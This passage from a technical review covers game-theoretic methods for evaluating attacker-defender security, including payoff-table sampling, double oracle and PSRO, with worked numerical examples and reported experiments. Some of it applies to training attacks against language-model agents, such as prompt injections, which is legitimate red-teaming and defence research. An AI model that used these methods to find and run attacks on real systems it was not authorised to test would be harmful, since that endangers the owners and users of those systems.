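4. Let the attacker always play a1, and let the defender play d0 and d1 with probability 0.5 each.

The exploitability of the result is at most 0.5. The attacker is playing a best response when the defender uses d0, which is half the time, and can gain at most 1 in the other half. The defender is playing a best response when it uses d1, and can also gain at most 1 in the other half.

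The procedure requires simulating 41 cells of a 441-cell table. In the company's original two-by-two table, it starts from D1, finds A2 and then finds D2. The defender uses each of its two defences half the time, and A2 succeeds 40 percent of the time. Always using D2 would reduce A2's success rate to 10 percent, so the exploitability is 30 percentage points. The procedure guarantees only that exploitability won't exceed 50 points, which is far too weak to show that a defence works.

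Better guarantees require many more cells. Fearnley and Savani prove in *Finding Approximate Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games via Payoff Queries* (2013) that any deterministic method guaranteeing exploitability below 0.5 needs a number of cells that grows in proportion to k². Choosing cells at random helps in theory, as in an algorithm they cite by Goldberg and Roth, which brings the exploitability of a zero-sum game down to g with a number of cells proportional to k log k / g². But even if the constant of proportionality were 1, reaching g = 0.1 would take fewer cells than the full table only when each side has more than about 650 strategies. For a table with a few dozen strategies, an analyst who simulates only some of the cells is relying on the game being easier than the worst case.

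### Minimum-regret-first search

*Searching for Approximate Equilibria in Empirical Games* (Jordan, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2008) proposed minimum-regret-first search, which looks for a single attacker-defender pair where neither side can gain much by switching strategy alone. For each pair simulated so far, it records the largest known gain to either side from switching. This is a lower bound on the pair's exploitability, because an unsimulated switch might gain more. The search takes the pair with the lowest bound and simulates one more switch from it, starting with the strategies that have most often brought gains before. Once it has simulated every switch from a pair, the bound is the true exploitability and the pair counts as confirmed.

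This search falls short on the company's two-by-two table. In every pair, one side gains by switching, so the search simulates the whole table, and the best pair it finds has an exploitability of 40. It can't find the mixed equilibrium because this version searches only over single strategies.

Jordan and colleagues tested the search on random five-player games with exact payoffs. In games with ten strategies per player, it simulated an average of 37 percent of the strategy combinations before confirming an equilibrium. An older method, which follows best responses and avoids combinations it has already visited, needed 42 percent. With five strategies per player, both needed a little over half. These averages cover only the 12 of 20 games at each size that had an equilibrium in which each player uses a single strategy. Both methods needed less than 0.2 percent of the combinations in congestion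 games, where repeated best responses always lead to an equilibrium. That guarantee does not hold for an attacker and defender who keep countering each other.

Wellman and colleagues describe a way to extend the search to mixtures. The analyst solves the parts of the table that are already complete, treats each equilibrium as a candidate, and then simulates the missing switches. A candidate is an equilibrium of the whole table if and only if no switch is profitable. In the three-by-three example, the analyst could solve the four cells for D1, D2, A1 and A2, then check the answer by simulating four more.

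When payoffs are noisy, the analyst must also decide how many runs to give each combination of strategies. Minimum-regret-first search gives the same number to every combination it visits. Jordan and colleagues therefore proposed information-gain search, which adds runs where they should most change the estimated probability that each combination has the lowest regret. They tested it on a game with 35 combinations built from the supply-chain tournament, with two levels of added noise. Information-gain search beat an earlier sampling method at both levels, but at the higher level it did about as well as minimum-regret-first search with 30 runs per combination.

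### Progressive sampling with pruning

A more cautious approach is to start by simulating every cell and stop spending runs on those that can't matter. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues do this in rounds:

1. Run every remaining cell the same number of times and calculate an error e that, with high probability, no payoff estimate exceeds.
2. Drop whatever the estimates rule out. If the analyst wants only equilibria in single strategies, this means any pair where one side's estimated regret is above 2e. For mixed equilibria, it means any strategy that another strategy beats by at least 2e against every remaining opponent.
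3. Increase the number of runs, usually by doubling it, and repeat until e is small enough.

The margin is 2e because each comparison involves two payoffs, and each may be off by e. The rule for mixed equilibria prunes less, because it removes a strategy only if that strategy does worse against every opponent. But its final guarantee covers all the equilibria of the table, while minimum-regret-first search gives a guarantee only for the pairs it has confirmed.

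In zero-sum games with 30 strategies per side, pruning needed about 40 percent fewer samples than sampling every cell equally to guarantee the same error under Hoeffding's inequality. With five strategies per side it needed 74 percent more, because the early rounds used more samples than they saved. Pruning also failed in a game called Grab the Dollar, in which many pairs have identical payoffs and few strategies beat another by a clear margin. The same problem could arise in security work if the pool contains many versions of one trained agent that perform about equally well.

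### Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling

Lanier and colleagues keep every cell in the table but simulate only some of them and predict the rest. They designed their method, Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling (RWPS), for the outer loop of EGTA, where each round adds strategies to both pools. It works as follows:

1. Describe each strategy with a list of numbers that doesn't require running the simulator. For a trained agent, this could be the average and spread of its actions in 32 fixed test situations. The simplest description is a label that just tells the strategies apart.
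2. Train three small neural networks to predict both sides' payoffs from the two descriptions. Each network learns from a different resample of all the cells simulated so far, including those from earlier rounds. Their average prediction fills each missing cell, and their disagreement measures how uncertain it is.
3. Solve 32 random variants of the filled table, each of which leaves out a fifth of the strategies and redraws the predicted payoffs within their uncertainty. Average each side's equilibrium mixtures over the 32 solutions.
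4. Give each unsimulated cell a score, which is the attack's average probability times the defence's average probability times the uncertainty of the cell.
5. Simulate the cells with the highest scores, but 15 percent of the time pick a cell at random instead. Retrain the networks between batches and continue until the budget runs out.

The score favours cells that are both uncertain and important to the equilibrium. Because the first guess at the supports may be wrong, the method blends each average mixture with a uniform one, which gets a weight of 25 percent. If all the variants of the three-by-three example agree on the equilibrium, blending lowers the probabilities of A1 and D2 from 0.6 to about 0.53 and gives A3 and D3 about 0.08 each. The A3-D3 cell would then need roughly 40 times the uncertainty of the A1-D2 cell to get the same score.

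The method picks some pairs at random because the descriptions can be misleading. Two attack agents might act identically in all 32 test situations but very differently elsewhere. If one of them is weak and well tested, the networks will predict that the other is weak too. Lanier and colleagues prove that any deterministic rule that relies only on the descriptions and the payoffs already simulated can miss a strong attack in this way unless it simulates every pair. In their tests, which included no such misleading descriptions, varying the share of random picks from zero to 30 percent made little difference.

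### Tests on games with known payoffs

The main comparison used two invented general-sum games with 21 strategies per side. In the first, which has supports of two, every strategy has a hidden quality, and the payoffs depend mostly on the product of the two sides' qualities. The second, which has supports of 12, is Colonel Blotto, in which each side divides five soldiers among three battlefields. The pools grew from three to 14 strategies per side over twelve rounds. In each round, the budget was enough for four runs per cell on 5 percent of the current table.

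The table gives exploitability after the twelfth round, averaged over 16 repetitions. Exploitability is measured in the full game, which has 21 strategies per side, and is expressed as a fraction of the payoff range.

| Method | Hidden quality | Colonel Blotto | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWPS | 0.024 | 0.082 | 256 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 0.091 | 0.222 | 256 |
| Information-gain search | 0.113 | 0.276 | 256 |
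| Random cells, no learned predictions | 0.113 | 0.293 | 256 |
| Progressive sampling | 0.223 | 0.627 | 256 |
| Every cell | 0.036 | 0.045 | 784 |

RWPS did best on both games among the methods with a limited budget. In the hidden-quality game, it also scored slightly better than simulating every cell, though the difference could be due to chance. On Colonel Blotto, simulating every cell was clearly better than RWPS but took about three times as much simulation. This is consistent with the earlier count that the analyst needs 82 percent of the table to confirm an equilibrium in that game.

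The budget was far too small for progressive sampling. One version's published schedule starts with 294 runs per cell, while the budget for the largest table was enough for about ten cells at four runs each. None of the versions pruned anything. In a separate test on fixed tables, two of them matched RWPS, but only with 100 times as many runs as a full table normally takes.

RWPS was behind minimum-regret-first search in the first round of the hidden-quality game (0.262 compared with 0.180), when it had almost no data. It took the lead later by reusing old simulations. To separate the effects of the predictions and the score, Lanier and colleagues kept the predictions but picked the cells at random. Exploitability was then 0.058 in the hidden-quality game and 0.162 on Colonel Blotto. The learned predictions therefore account for 62 percent of the improvement over the random method in the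 table, and the score for the other 38 percent. Scoring cells by uncertainty alone gave 0.040 and 0.116, better than picking at random but worse than the full score.

The hidden-quality game suits this method unusually well because a simple model with one number per attack and one per defence can reproduce its payoffs, and the descriptions contain the hidden qualities themselves. In a smaller test with five repetitions, Lanier and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random numbers. The exploitability of RWPS rose from 0.045 to 0.060, while minimum-regret-first search, which doesn't use descriptions, stayed at 0.053. The Colonel Blotto result is more convincing, because that game's payoffs are much harder to predict and RWPS still beat the other limited-budget methods by a wide margin.

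### Tests on network simulators

Lanier and colleagues also tested the method on CyGym, a simulator of attacks on computer networks, and on ANSG, their network of language-model agents. Both tests started with a mostly complete table. The CyGym table had six strategies per side and 11 missing cells, and the ANSG table had seven per side and 13 missing cells. The researchers measured how many of the missing cells each method had to simulate before its exploitability reached the lowest level that any method achieved.

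RWPS needed one cell on each simulator, while random sampling and minimum-regret-first search needed most of the cells. On CyGym, RWPS did almost as well when it picked cells at random, so most of its advantage came from its predictions. The score mattered more on ANSG, where RWPS needed four cells without it instead of one. The neural networks predicted ANSG's missing cells worse than a plain average would have, so the researchers used a simpler model there, which predicts each payoff from how well the attack and the defence did in other cells.

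On a third simulator, Cyberwheel, the differences between strategies were smaller than the noise in the payoffs, so every method that simulated any cells did about equally well. These sweeps are weaker evidence than the twelve-round tests, because no method could save more than 13 cells. They also don't show whether the advantage would build up over many rounds on a realistic simulator, as it did in the invented games.

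### Limiting the damage from wrong predictions

In all these tests the researchers could check the answers against a complete table, but an analyst who skips cells to save money can't. The uniform 2e bound is little help, because one badly predicted cell makes e large even if neither side ever plays it. Lanier and colleagues prove a chain of tighter bounds, which count a cell's error only to the extent that the players use that cell in equilibrium.

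Let E(a, d) = Û(a, d) − U(a, d) be the error in the attacker's payoff, and let x and y be the attacker's and defender's equilibrium mixtures in the estimated table. For any attack a in the table:

U(a, y) = Û(a, y) − E(a, y) ≤ Û(x, y) − E(a, y) = U(x, y) + E(x, y) − E(a, y)

The attacker's regret is therefore at most the largest value of E(x, y) − E(a, y). Only overestimating the attacks that the attacker uses or underestimating an alternative can raise it. The same argument works for the defender.

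The other bounds in the chain are simpler but looser. F(a, d) is the absolute value of the error. The last column gives each bound's value for the earlier example in which A2's measured success rate against D1 was 10 points too low and the true exploitability was about 2.5 points.

| Bound | Limit on the attacker's regret | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | E(x, y) + max over a of −E(a, y) | 2.5 |
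| Two-term | F(x, y) + max over a of F(a, y) | 6.4 |
| Support-weighted | 2 × max over a of F(a, y) | 8.9 |
| Uniform | 2e | 20 |

In 240 test runs on tables with 21 strategies per side, the signed bound averaged a quarter of the uniform bound. Its median was 2.3 times the true exploitability, compared with 11.4 times for the uniform bound. Both figures include a small allowance for the solver's error.

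However, calculating E or F requires the true payoffs, so an analyst can't use the tight bounds on a real problem. Lanier and colleagues acknowledge this when they report the tests, but their conclusion describes the bounds as needing no access to the true payoffs. That is correct only for a separate result, the optimistic certificate. To calculate it for the attacker, the analyst does the following:

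1. Fill every unsimulated cell with the highest payoff the attacker could possibly get.
2. Find the attack that does best against the defender's mixture in this table.
3. Subtract the measured payoff of the attacker's own mixture.
4. Add a margin for noise in the simulated cells and for the solver's error.

The analyst repeats this for the defender and takes the larger result. The calculation is valid only if the analyst has simulated every played attack against every played defence.

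Suppose nobody has simulated A3 against D2 in the three-by-three example. To compute the certificate, the analyst has to assume that A3 always succeeds there, which would give it a success rate of 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 100 = 72 percent against the defender's mixture. That is 38 points above the equilibrium's 34 percent, so the certificate can't be lower than 38 points. Once the analyst simulates the cell and finds a success rate of 20 percent, A3's rate against the mixture drops to 24 percent and A3 no longer affects the result.

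In practice the certificate was very loose. Lanier and colleagues calculated it for 48 runs in which they had simulated the 80 or 360 cells from the earlier count, four times each. It held every time, but averaged about 0.94 of the payoff range in two versions of the hidden-quality game and 0.52 on Colonel Blotto. Average true exploitability in these games ranged from 0.017 to 0.062. Noise alone added 0.48 to the certificate. Most of the rest arose because the final equilibrium sometimes used strategies outside the supports the researchers had planned for, so some of the necessary cells had not been simulated.

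The analyst can fill in the missing cells by solving the table, simulating any missing cells the new equilibrium requires, and repeating until none are missing. This takes at most n_D + n_A rounds and never simulates more cells than the full table contains. It also exposes strong attacks that a misleading description can hide, because it tests every attack against every defence in the equilibrium.

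Reducing the noise margin is more expensive. With 80 cells to cover and noise of a tenth of the payoff range, Lanier and colleagues calculate these costs:

| Certified exploitability | Runs per cell | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 1,280 |
| 0.10 | 101 | 8,080 |
| 0.05 | 408 | 32,640 |

Simulating all 441 cells four times each takes 1,764 runs, so certifying 0.05 takes about 18 times as many, even with most of the table left out. If each run records only success or failure, the noise can be five times as large as assumed here, which would require about 25 times as many runs.

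## Training new attackers and defenders: double oracle and PSRO

Choosing cells well reduces the work needed to estimate a payoff table, but it can't find attacks that aren't already in the table. The outer loop of EGTA adds new strategies, and the two standard ways to run it are double oracle and its successor, policy-space response oracles (PSRO).

### Double oracle

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced double oracle for a robot playing laser tag. An adversary hides sensors in a building, and the robot must reach a goal while spending as little time as possible in view. A table of every possible route would be far too large, but a standard shortest-path program can quickly find the best route against any given mixture of sensor placements. The program is an example of a response oracle, a procedure that takes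 an opponent mixture and returns a best response to it, and double oracle uses one for each side.

In attacker-defender terms, the inputs are one arbitrary strategy per side, the two oracles and a tolerance. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Solve the restricted game. The output is an equilibrium mixture for each side.
2. Give the defender's mixture to the attacker's oracle. It returns the best attack in the full game, whose success rate is the most that any attacker can get against this mixture.
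3. Give the attacker's mixture to the defender's oracle. It returns the best defence in the full game, whose success rate is the least that any defender can concede to this mixture.
4. If the two rates differ by less than the tolerance, stop and return the mixtures. Otherwise add both strategies to the table and start again.

The value of the full game, which is the success rate at its equilibrium, lies between these two rates. The defender can hold every attacker at or below the first rate by playing its mixture, and the attacker can guarantee at least the second by playing its own. The gap between the rates is the sum of the two sides' regrets, so when it reaches zero, the restricted equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. With exact oracles and finitely many strategies, the gap must eventually reach zero, though the loop may have to add every strategy first.

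On a coarse map with 32 possible sensor placements, double oracle took 1.9 seconds and 15 rounds, while a linear program for the whole game took 56.8 seconds. On a finer map with 92 placements, double oracle took 18 seconds and the linear program took nearly two and a half hours, though the linear program was also running short of memory. The route search took at least 90 percent of double oracle's running time.

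### The running example, one side at a time

Double oracle normally adds a strategy to each side in every round. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version that alternates between the sides, which makes the effect of each addition easier to see.

With the company's original two-by-two table, the defender plays D1 with probability 0.4, the attacker plays A1 with probability 0.6, and attacks succeed 34 percent of the time. By searching, the attacker then finds a new attack, A3 (not the A3 of the earlier examples), which succeeds 55 percent of the time against D1 and 45 percent against D2. Against the defender's mixture, A3 succeeds 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 45 = 49 percent of the time, 15 points above the previous 34 percent.

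The defender has to adjust its mixture. If it plays D1 with probability p, A1 succeeds (50 − 40p) percent of the time and A3 succeeds (45 + 10p) percent of the time. The two rates are equal at p = 0.1, where both are 46 percent and A2's is only 16 percent. The attacker's new mixture is A1 with probability 0.2 and A3 with probability 0.8.

It is now the defender's turn to search, and it finds D3, which concedes 25, 35 and 20 percent to A1, A2 and A3. Against the attacker's new mixture that comes to 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 20 = 21 percent, less than half of 46. The table is now:

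| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 10 | 70 | 55 |
| D2 | 50 | 10 | 45 |
| D3 | 25 | 35 | 20 |

At the new equilibrium, the defender plays D2 with probability 0.2 and D3 with probability 0.8, the attacker splits evenly between A1 and A2, and attacks succeed 30 percent of the time. If these six strategies are the whole of the full game, the bounds at each stage are:

| Table | Solution | Lower bound | Upper bound |
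|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 against D1 and D2 | 34 | 29 | 49 |
| With A3 added | 46 | 21 | 46 |
| With D3 added | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The estimated risk rose from 34 to 46 percent and then fell to 30, although the full game never changed. The 34 percent estimate left out A3, so it was too low for a defender limited to D1 and D2, and the 46 percent estimate was too high because it left out D3. An analyst who stops after the attacker's turn will tend to report a higher risk than one who stops after the defender's, so the bounds are more informative than the latest solution. Adding strategies to both sides at once would have hidden the rise. The risk from the attacker's original mixture is only 29 percent against D3, so D3 would have been added together with A3, and the estimate would have gone straight from 34 to 30.

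Many analysts stop when the solution changes by less than a threshold between rounds. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026), which uses double oracle in a game between attackers and defenders, describes this as the more common rule. This rule is weaker than checking the gap between the bounds, because the solution can also barely change when a search was poor or when a new attack and a new defence cancelled each other out.

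Neither D1 nor A3 has any probability in the final equilibrium, but the analyst should keep both in the table. Suppose the defender later finds D4, against which A1 and A2 each succeed 10 percent of the time and A3 succeeds 90 percent of the time. If A3 had been removed from the table, the solution would be to always run D4, at an estimated risk of 10 percent, but an attacker who remembered A3 would succeed 90 percent of the time.

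### From double oracle to PSRO

A shortest-path program cannot find the best prompt injection. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey of the field by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), lists three ways in which PSRO generalises double oracle: the responses may be approximate, the payoffs come from simulation, and the mixture to train against need not be an equilibrium. PSRO takes as inputs a few starting strategies, a learning algorithm, a training budget and a meta-strategy solver, which is the rule that turns the payoff table into opponent mixtures.

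1. Simulate every pair of starting strategies and fill in the table. Lanctot and colleagues start with one agent per side that acts at random.
2. Run the meta-strategy solver on the table. The output is one mixture for each side.
3. Train a new attacker. At the start of each episode, draw one defence from the defender's mixture and let the attacker play against it, with its payoff as the reward. Train a new defender against the attacker's mixture in the same way.
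4. When the budget runs out, freeze both new agents, add them to the pools and simulate the missing pairs.
5. Go back to step 2, until a set number of rounds has passed or the estimated regret is low enough. The output is the pools, the table and a final mixture for each side.

In the example, a new attacker would face D2 in a fifth of its episodes and D3 in the rest. It would have to succeed more than 30 percent of the time to count as an improvement. If it succeeds 33 percent of the time, the attacker's regret is at least 3 percentage points, and better training might show that the regret is larger.

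The opponents stay fixed during training because most reinforcement learning assumes an environment that doesn't change. If both sides learn at once, they also tend to adapt to each other's particular behavior. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents together in a laser-tag video game, repeated this with different random seeds, and then matched agents from different runs. Agents scored lower with a partner from another run than with their training partner, by 34 percent on the smallest of three maps and 72 percent on the largest. With a parallel form of PSRO, the drops were 5.5 and 15 percent, respectively. In a game about gathering apples, where agents had little need to react to each other, the drop was below 1 percent with either training method.

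PSRO's advantage was less clear in Leduc poker, a small poker game. It did better against a fixed set of opponents than a method based on averaging past play, but that method eventually became less exploitable than PSRO.

### Which opponents to train against

The most common meta-strategy solver computes a Nash equilibrium of the current table. This concentrates training on the opponents that a competent adversary would use. But the equilibrium gives no weight to the rest of the pool, so the new strategy can overfit to the few opponents it trains against.

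Suppose training in the three-by-three example could produce either of two attacks, A4 or A5. A4 succeeds 35 percent of the time against D2 and D3 but 5 percent against D1. A5 succeeds 34 percent of the time against D2 and D3 and 80 percent against D1. The table shows each attack's score under four training targets.

| Target | D1 | D2 | D3 | A4's score | A5's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 35 | 34 |
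| Latest opponent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 35 | 34 |
| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 25 | 49 |
| Nash with a minimum of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 32 | 39 |

A4 scores one point higher than A5 against the Nash target. Once A4 is added, the defender can bring D1 back with a probability of about 0.12, and the solution rises only from 30 to 31.5 percent. A5 would have raised it to 34 percent. Because D1 is back in the mixture, the next round would select A5, so the mistake adds one round of training. An extra round takes little compute with a shortest-path program but a lot with a deep network.

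The simplest alternative is to train against only the latest opponent, which needs no payoff table. People often call this self-play, though Lanctot and colleagues call it iterated best response and treat two agents learning simultaneously as a separate case. Training only against the latest opponent can cycle through the same strategies, as it would in the company's original two-by-two table.

A uniform mixture over the whole pool turns PSRO into fictitious play, a procedure from 1951 in which each side responds to the average of all its opponent's past play. This mixture needs no payoff table and keeps every old opponent in training. But attackers then train as much against a hopeless early defence as against the best current one.

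Projected replicator dynamics, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced with PSRO, is a compromise. In replicator dynamics, a strategy's share of the mixture grows when it earns more than the mixture's average and shrinks when it earns less:

rate of change of x(a) = x(a) × (U(a, y) − U(x, y))

After each small step, the solver moves the mixture to the nearest one that gives each of the n strategies a probability of at least γ/n. The last row of the table above shows the equilibrium under this minimum with γ = 0.3. In Lanctot and colleagues' poker tests, exploitability was lowest with γ = 0.4, while winnings against fixed opponents were highest with γ = 0.1.

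Bighashdel and colleagues' survey covers several other solvers that regularise the target. One blends the Nash mixture with a uniform one. Another uses a quantal response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes but make worse ones less often. Regularised replicator dynamics stops early, once regret within the current table falls below a threshold, on the reasoning that an incomplete table isn't worth solving exactly.

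Rectified Nash aims instead to keep the pool of strategies varied. Each strategy trains only against the equilibrium opponents it already beats or ties with, so it builds on its strengths rather than fixing its weaknesses. The method was designed for symmetric games, where both sides have the same strategies. Attackers and defenders have different strategies, and a 30 percent success rate is neither a win nor a loss, so an analyst would first have to decide what counts as a tie.

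In general-sum games, training against one equilibrium can leave others unexplored. Some variants therefore use a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal coordinates the players' choices, though this is hard to imagine between an attacker and a defender. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) addresses a more realistic problem, in which the opponent knows the scenario but the defending team doesn't. A Nash solution relies on assumed probabilities for the scenarios, which the opponent may be able to change. The paper's version of double oracle therefore targets minimax regret, which limits how much worse the team does than if it had known the scenario.

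### The least exploitable mixture

In the running example, the sum of the two regrets rose from 20 points to 25, then fell to zero. As the table grows, the regret of its Nash solution can rise before it falls. The minimum-regret constrained profile avoids this by choosing the mixtures of strategies already in the pool that have the lowest regret in the full game.

With only D1 and D2 available, a defender playing the Nash mixture concedes up to 49 percent once the attacker finds A3. Playing D1 with probability 0.1 would have limited this to 46 percent, but the analyst can't calculate that from the two-by-two table because A3 isn't in it. In zero-sum games, Anytime PSRO finds the better mixture by continually training an attacker against the defender's current mixture while shifting that mixture towards the defences that do best against the attacker.

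A pool's least exploitable mixture can't become more exploitable as the pool grows. That was the original argument for training against this mixture, but the survey reports an objection from Wang and colleagues (2022) that the same is true however the analyst built the pool. They proposed using the mixture to compare pools instead. If one team trains with Nash targets and another with uniform targets, the difference in regret between a Nash mixture and a uniform one reflects both the quality of the pools and the choice of mixture. Comparing the least exploitable mixture that each pool allows is fairer.

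*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* makes such a comparison on 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game. Each figure is the estimated average of the two sides' regrets for the pool's best mixture, over four runs. Every method had the same number of simulator steps.

| Method | After 19 million steps | After 154 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.579 | 0.193 |
| Uniform | 0.500 | 0.230 |
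| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.366 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.191 |
| Nash with a diversity bonus | 0.670 | 0.211 |
| Uniform with a diversity bonus | 0.554 | 0.149 |
| Nash with one shared network | 0.337 | 0.142 |
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.046 |

Projected replicator dynamics, the solver designed to prevent overfitting, had the worst final result. Nash and Anytime PSRO ended about equal, although Anytime PSRO was ahead early. These results suggest that mixing in other opponents doesn't reliably prevent overfitting to the Nash mixture, though such overfitting is a real risk.

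Global PSRO clearly performed best. In each round it trains candidate responses to several mixtures, one from an ordinary solver and the rest chosen at random. It estimates how exploitable the pool would be with each candidate added, and keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate. It also adds the opponent it trained to make that estimate. Between A4 and A5, this rule would favour A5, which raises the attacker's guaranteed success rate by more. Picking a candidate at random, or training only against the solver's mixture, lost much of the benefit. In Kuhn poker, a tiny game, a plain Nash target did as well or slightly better, since a few strategies soon cover most of the game.

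In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) designed the solver with AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to rewrite code repeatedly. It kept the versions of the solver that gave low exploitability on four training games. The resulting solver was effective but convoluted, so they removed parts one at a time to see which mattered. The simplified solver subtracts the pool's average payoff from each strategy's payoff, then shifts probability towards strategies that have been above average. It runs for longer as the pool grows and returns the average of its mixtures over time. On a typical unseen game, its exploitability was about 13 percent lower than the unsimplified version's. Both versions ranked in the top three on all 18 games, against solvers that included Nash, uniform and projected replicator dynamics. These tests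 used exact best responses and small games, so they don't show how well the solver works with badly trained opponents.

### Changing what the response learns

Even with a good target, a new attack may be nearly a copy of an old one. Diversity methods add a bonus to the training reward for attacks that differ from earlier ones. The survey distinguishes behavioural diversity, which rewards different actions, from response diversity, which rewards a different pattern of payoffs against the opponents in the pool. An injection in French and the same one in English differ in behaviour, but if they succeed equally often against every defence, the second adds no new information to the payoff table. Response diversity would give it no bonus, which seems the better rule for an analyst looking for gaps in a defence.

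A diversity bonus can also reward attacks that are unusual but not useful. In the Goofspiel comparison, the bonus lowered the final figure from 0.230 to 0.149 for uniform targets but raised it slightly for Nash targets. Global PSRO benefited from diversity overall when it used the bonus to generate candidates and then evaluated them by the quality of the pool.

History-aware training is meant to prevent forgetting. A new attacker that trains only against the current defence mixture may lose the ability to beat an earlier mixture, and the defender can then do better by returning to that earlier mixture. Wright and colleagues (2019), whose work the survey describes, mix earlier training targets into the current one. The result resembles a uniform target, but it reuses past mixtures instead of weighting every strategy equally, so it excludes any defence that was never in a mixture.

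In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced reinforcement learning altogether by asking the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to write each response as a Python program. The prompt contains the rules of the game and either the source code of the main opponents in the current mixture or a summary of that code. They separately tried using the first program the model wrote, letting the model revise a losing program up to ten times, and using AlphaEvolve to mutate and test many programs.

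The resulting strategies played matches of 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs from past competitions. AlphaEvolve's mixture won by an average of 50 points and lost by 25 at worst. The mixture from simple revision won by an average of 160 and lost by 38 at worst. PSRO with reinforcement learning lost by an average of 109 and by 423 at worst. AlphaEvolve, the most thorough of the three program searches, gave the safest play but the smallest winnings, because PSRO trains against the strongest opponents in the pool and gives little reward for beating weak ones. A defence trained this way might likewise be less effective than a specialised filter against crude, common attacks. The generated programs are readable, so a defender who lost to one could see how it worked.

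### Making each round cheaper

Training usually accounts for most of the computation in PSRO. Running several rounds in parallel can shorten the training time, though it doesn't reduce the total computation. Lanctot and colleagues fix the number of levels in advance and train all of them at once, each against the latest saved copies of the levels below. These copies are always slightly out of date, which reduces accuracy somewhat. Pipeline PSRO works in a similar way.

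Transfer reduces the computation by reusing what earlier agents learned. NeuPL represents the whole pool with one neural network, which takes the opponent mixture as an input, so a new response starts with the skills of all the others. In the Goofspiel comparison, this shared network cut the final figure for Nash targets from 0.193 to 0.142. Mixed-Oracle learns a separate response to each opposing strategy and combines their estimates of how good each action is, weighted by the current mixture. Most of the learning is still usable when the mixture changes.

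If the simulator is slow, the analyst can train a world model, a neural network that predicts what the simulator would do, and use it for part of the attackers' and defenders' training. Smith and Wellman (2023) trained such a model while PSRO was running. An attacker may learn to exploit mistakes in the model that aren't in the simulator, so the payoff table should still come from the simulator.

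*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) reduces the simulation needed by training both sides from the same recorded games. Normally the attacker and the defender each need their own training episodes. Here the two current mixtures play each other once, and both new agents learn from the recordings. This failed at first in Leduc poker because the recordings rarely contained the unusual moves that a better response would need. When each side sometimes acted like the response it was training, the method came close to ordinary PSRO with half as many training episodes.

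They also proved a bound for zero-sum games. If the players make these exploratory moves with probability δ, and each response is within ε of the best one against the altered mixtures, the final regret is at most ε + 2Rδ, where R is the payoff range. But the method worked best at δ = 0.5, where 2Rδ equals R and the bound is useless. The evidence for the method therefore comes from the experiments, which also included three simulated movement games with similar results.

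Re-solving the table from scratch after each addition also wastes information. Some versions of double oracle keep a running weight for each strategy and multiply it after every round by an amount that depends on the strategy's payoff. When they add a new strategy, they usually reset all the weights to be equal. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead gives the new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been there from the start. This takes only one extra calculation, because a strategy's total past payoff is the number of rounds times its payoff against the opponent's average mixture.

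Suppose the company has played D1 with probability 0.4 for ten rounds. A1 and A2 have each averaged 34 percent, and A3 would have averaged 49 percent. With a learning rate of 0.01 per percentage point, A3's weight is exp(0.01 × 10 × 15), or about 4.5 times that of each older attack, so it starts with a probability of 69 percent instead of a third. This may rely too heavily on past rounds, since the defender is about to change its strategy. A second version of the method divides the exponent by a discount, and a discount of 3 would start A3 at 45 percent. Across matrix games, poker and Goofspiel, a suitable discount could give much lower exploitability than either using the full history or resetting.

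A company may also have to solve a similar game every time its systems change. In *CAP-DO*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied inspection games in which a defender checks three targets and an attacker strikes three, with up to 9,880 options per side. They trained a model on solved games to predict which options double oracle tends to need, then started each new game with the model's top choices instead of an arbitrary pair. Stopping still depends on the gap between the two bounds, calculated over all the options in the new game, so a poor suggestion slows the search but can't cause it to accept a weak defence. With a fixed limit on rounds, this method solved more games to the required gap than starting from scratch did, and needed fewer best-response searches.

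The same paper proves that if no payoff changes by more than δ, the gap for an existing pair of mixtures grows by at most 2δ. This helps in deciding when to run the loop again. Suppose the company has a defence mixture with a gap of 4 percentage points, and a software update changes each attack's success rate by no more than 3 points. The gap is then at most 10 points, and the company can decide whether that is still acceptable before training further.

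## How far the restricted equilibrium can be trusted

An equilibrium of the estimated table can fail in the full game because of sampling error or because of strategies missing from the table. The attacker's regret shows the two errors separately. Let x and y again be the attacker's and defender's mixtures. Let M be the highest success rate that any attack in the full game achieves against y, and T the highest that any attack in the table achieves. Then:

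attacker's full-game regret = (M − T) + (T − U(x, y))

The regret within the restricted game is at most 2e if every estimated payoff is within e of its true value. This bound does not cover the advantage of attacks that nobody has found.

Suppose the company's original two-by-two table lists A2's measured success rate against D1 as 60 percent instead of 70. The full game also contains A3 from the double oracle example, which succeeds 55 percent of the time against D1 and 45 percent against D2. The attacker's full-game regret is then about 15 points, of which 2.5 come from sampling error and nearly 13 from the missing attack. Running the simulator until the payoffs are exact removes the sampling error, but it also shifts the defender's mixture slightly, which raises the missing attack's contribution to 15 points and leaves the total almost unchanged.

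### What double oracle guarantees

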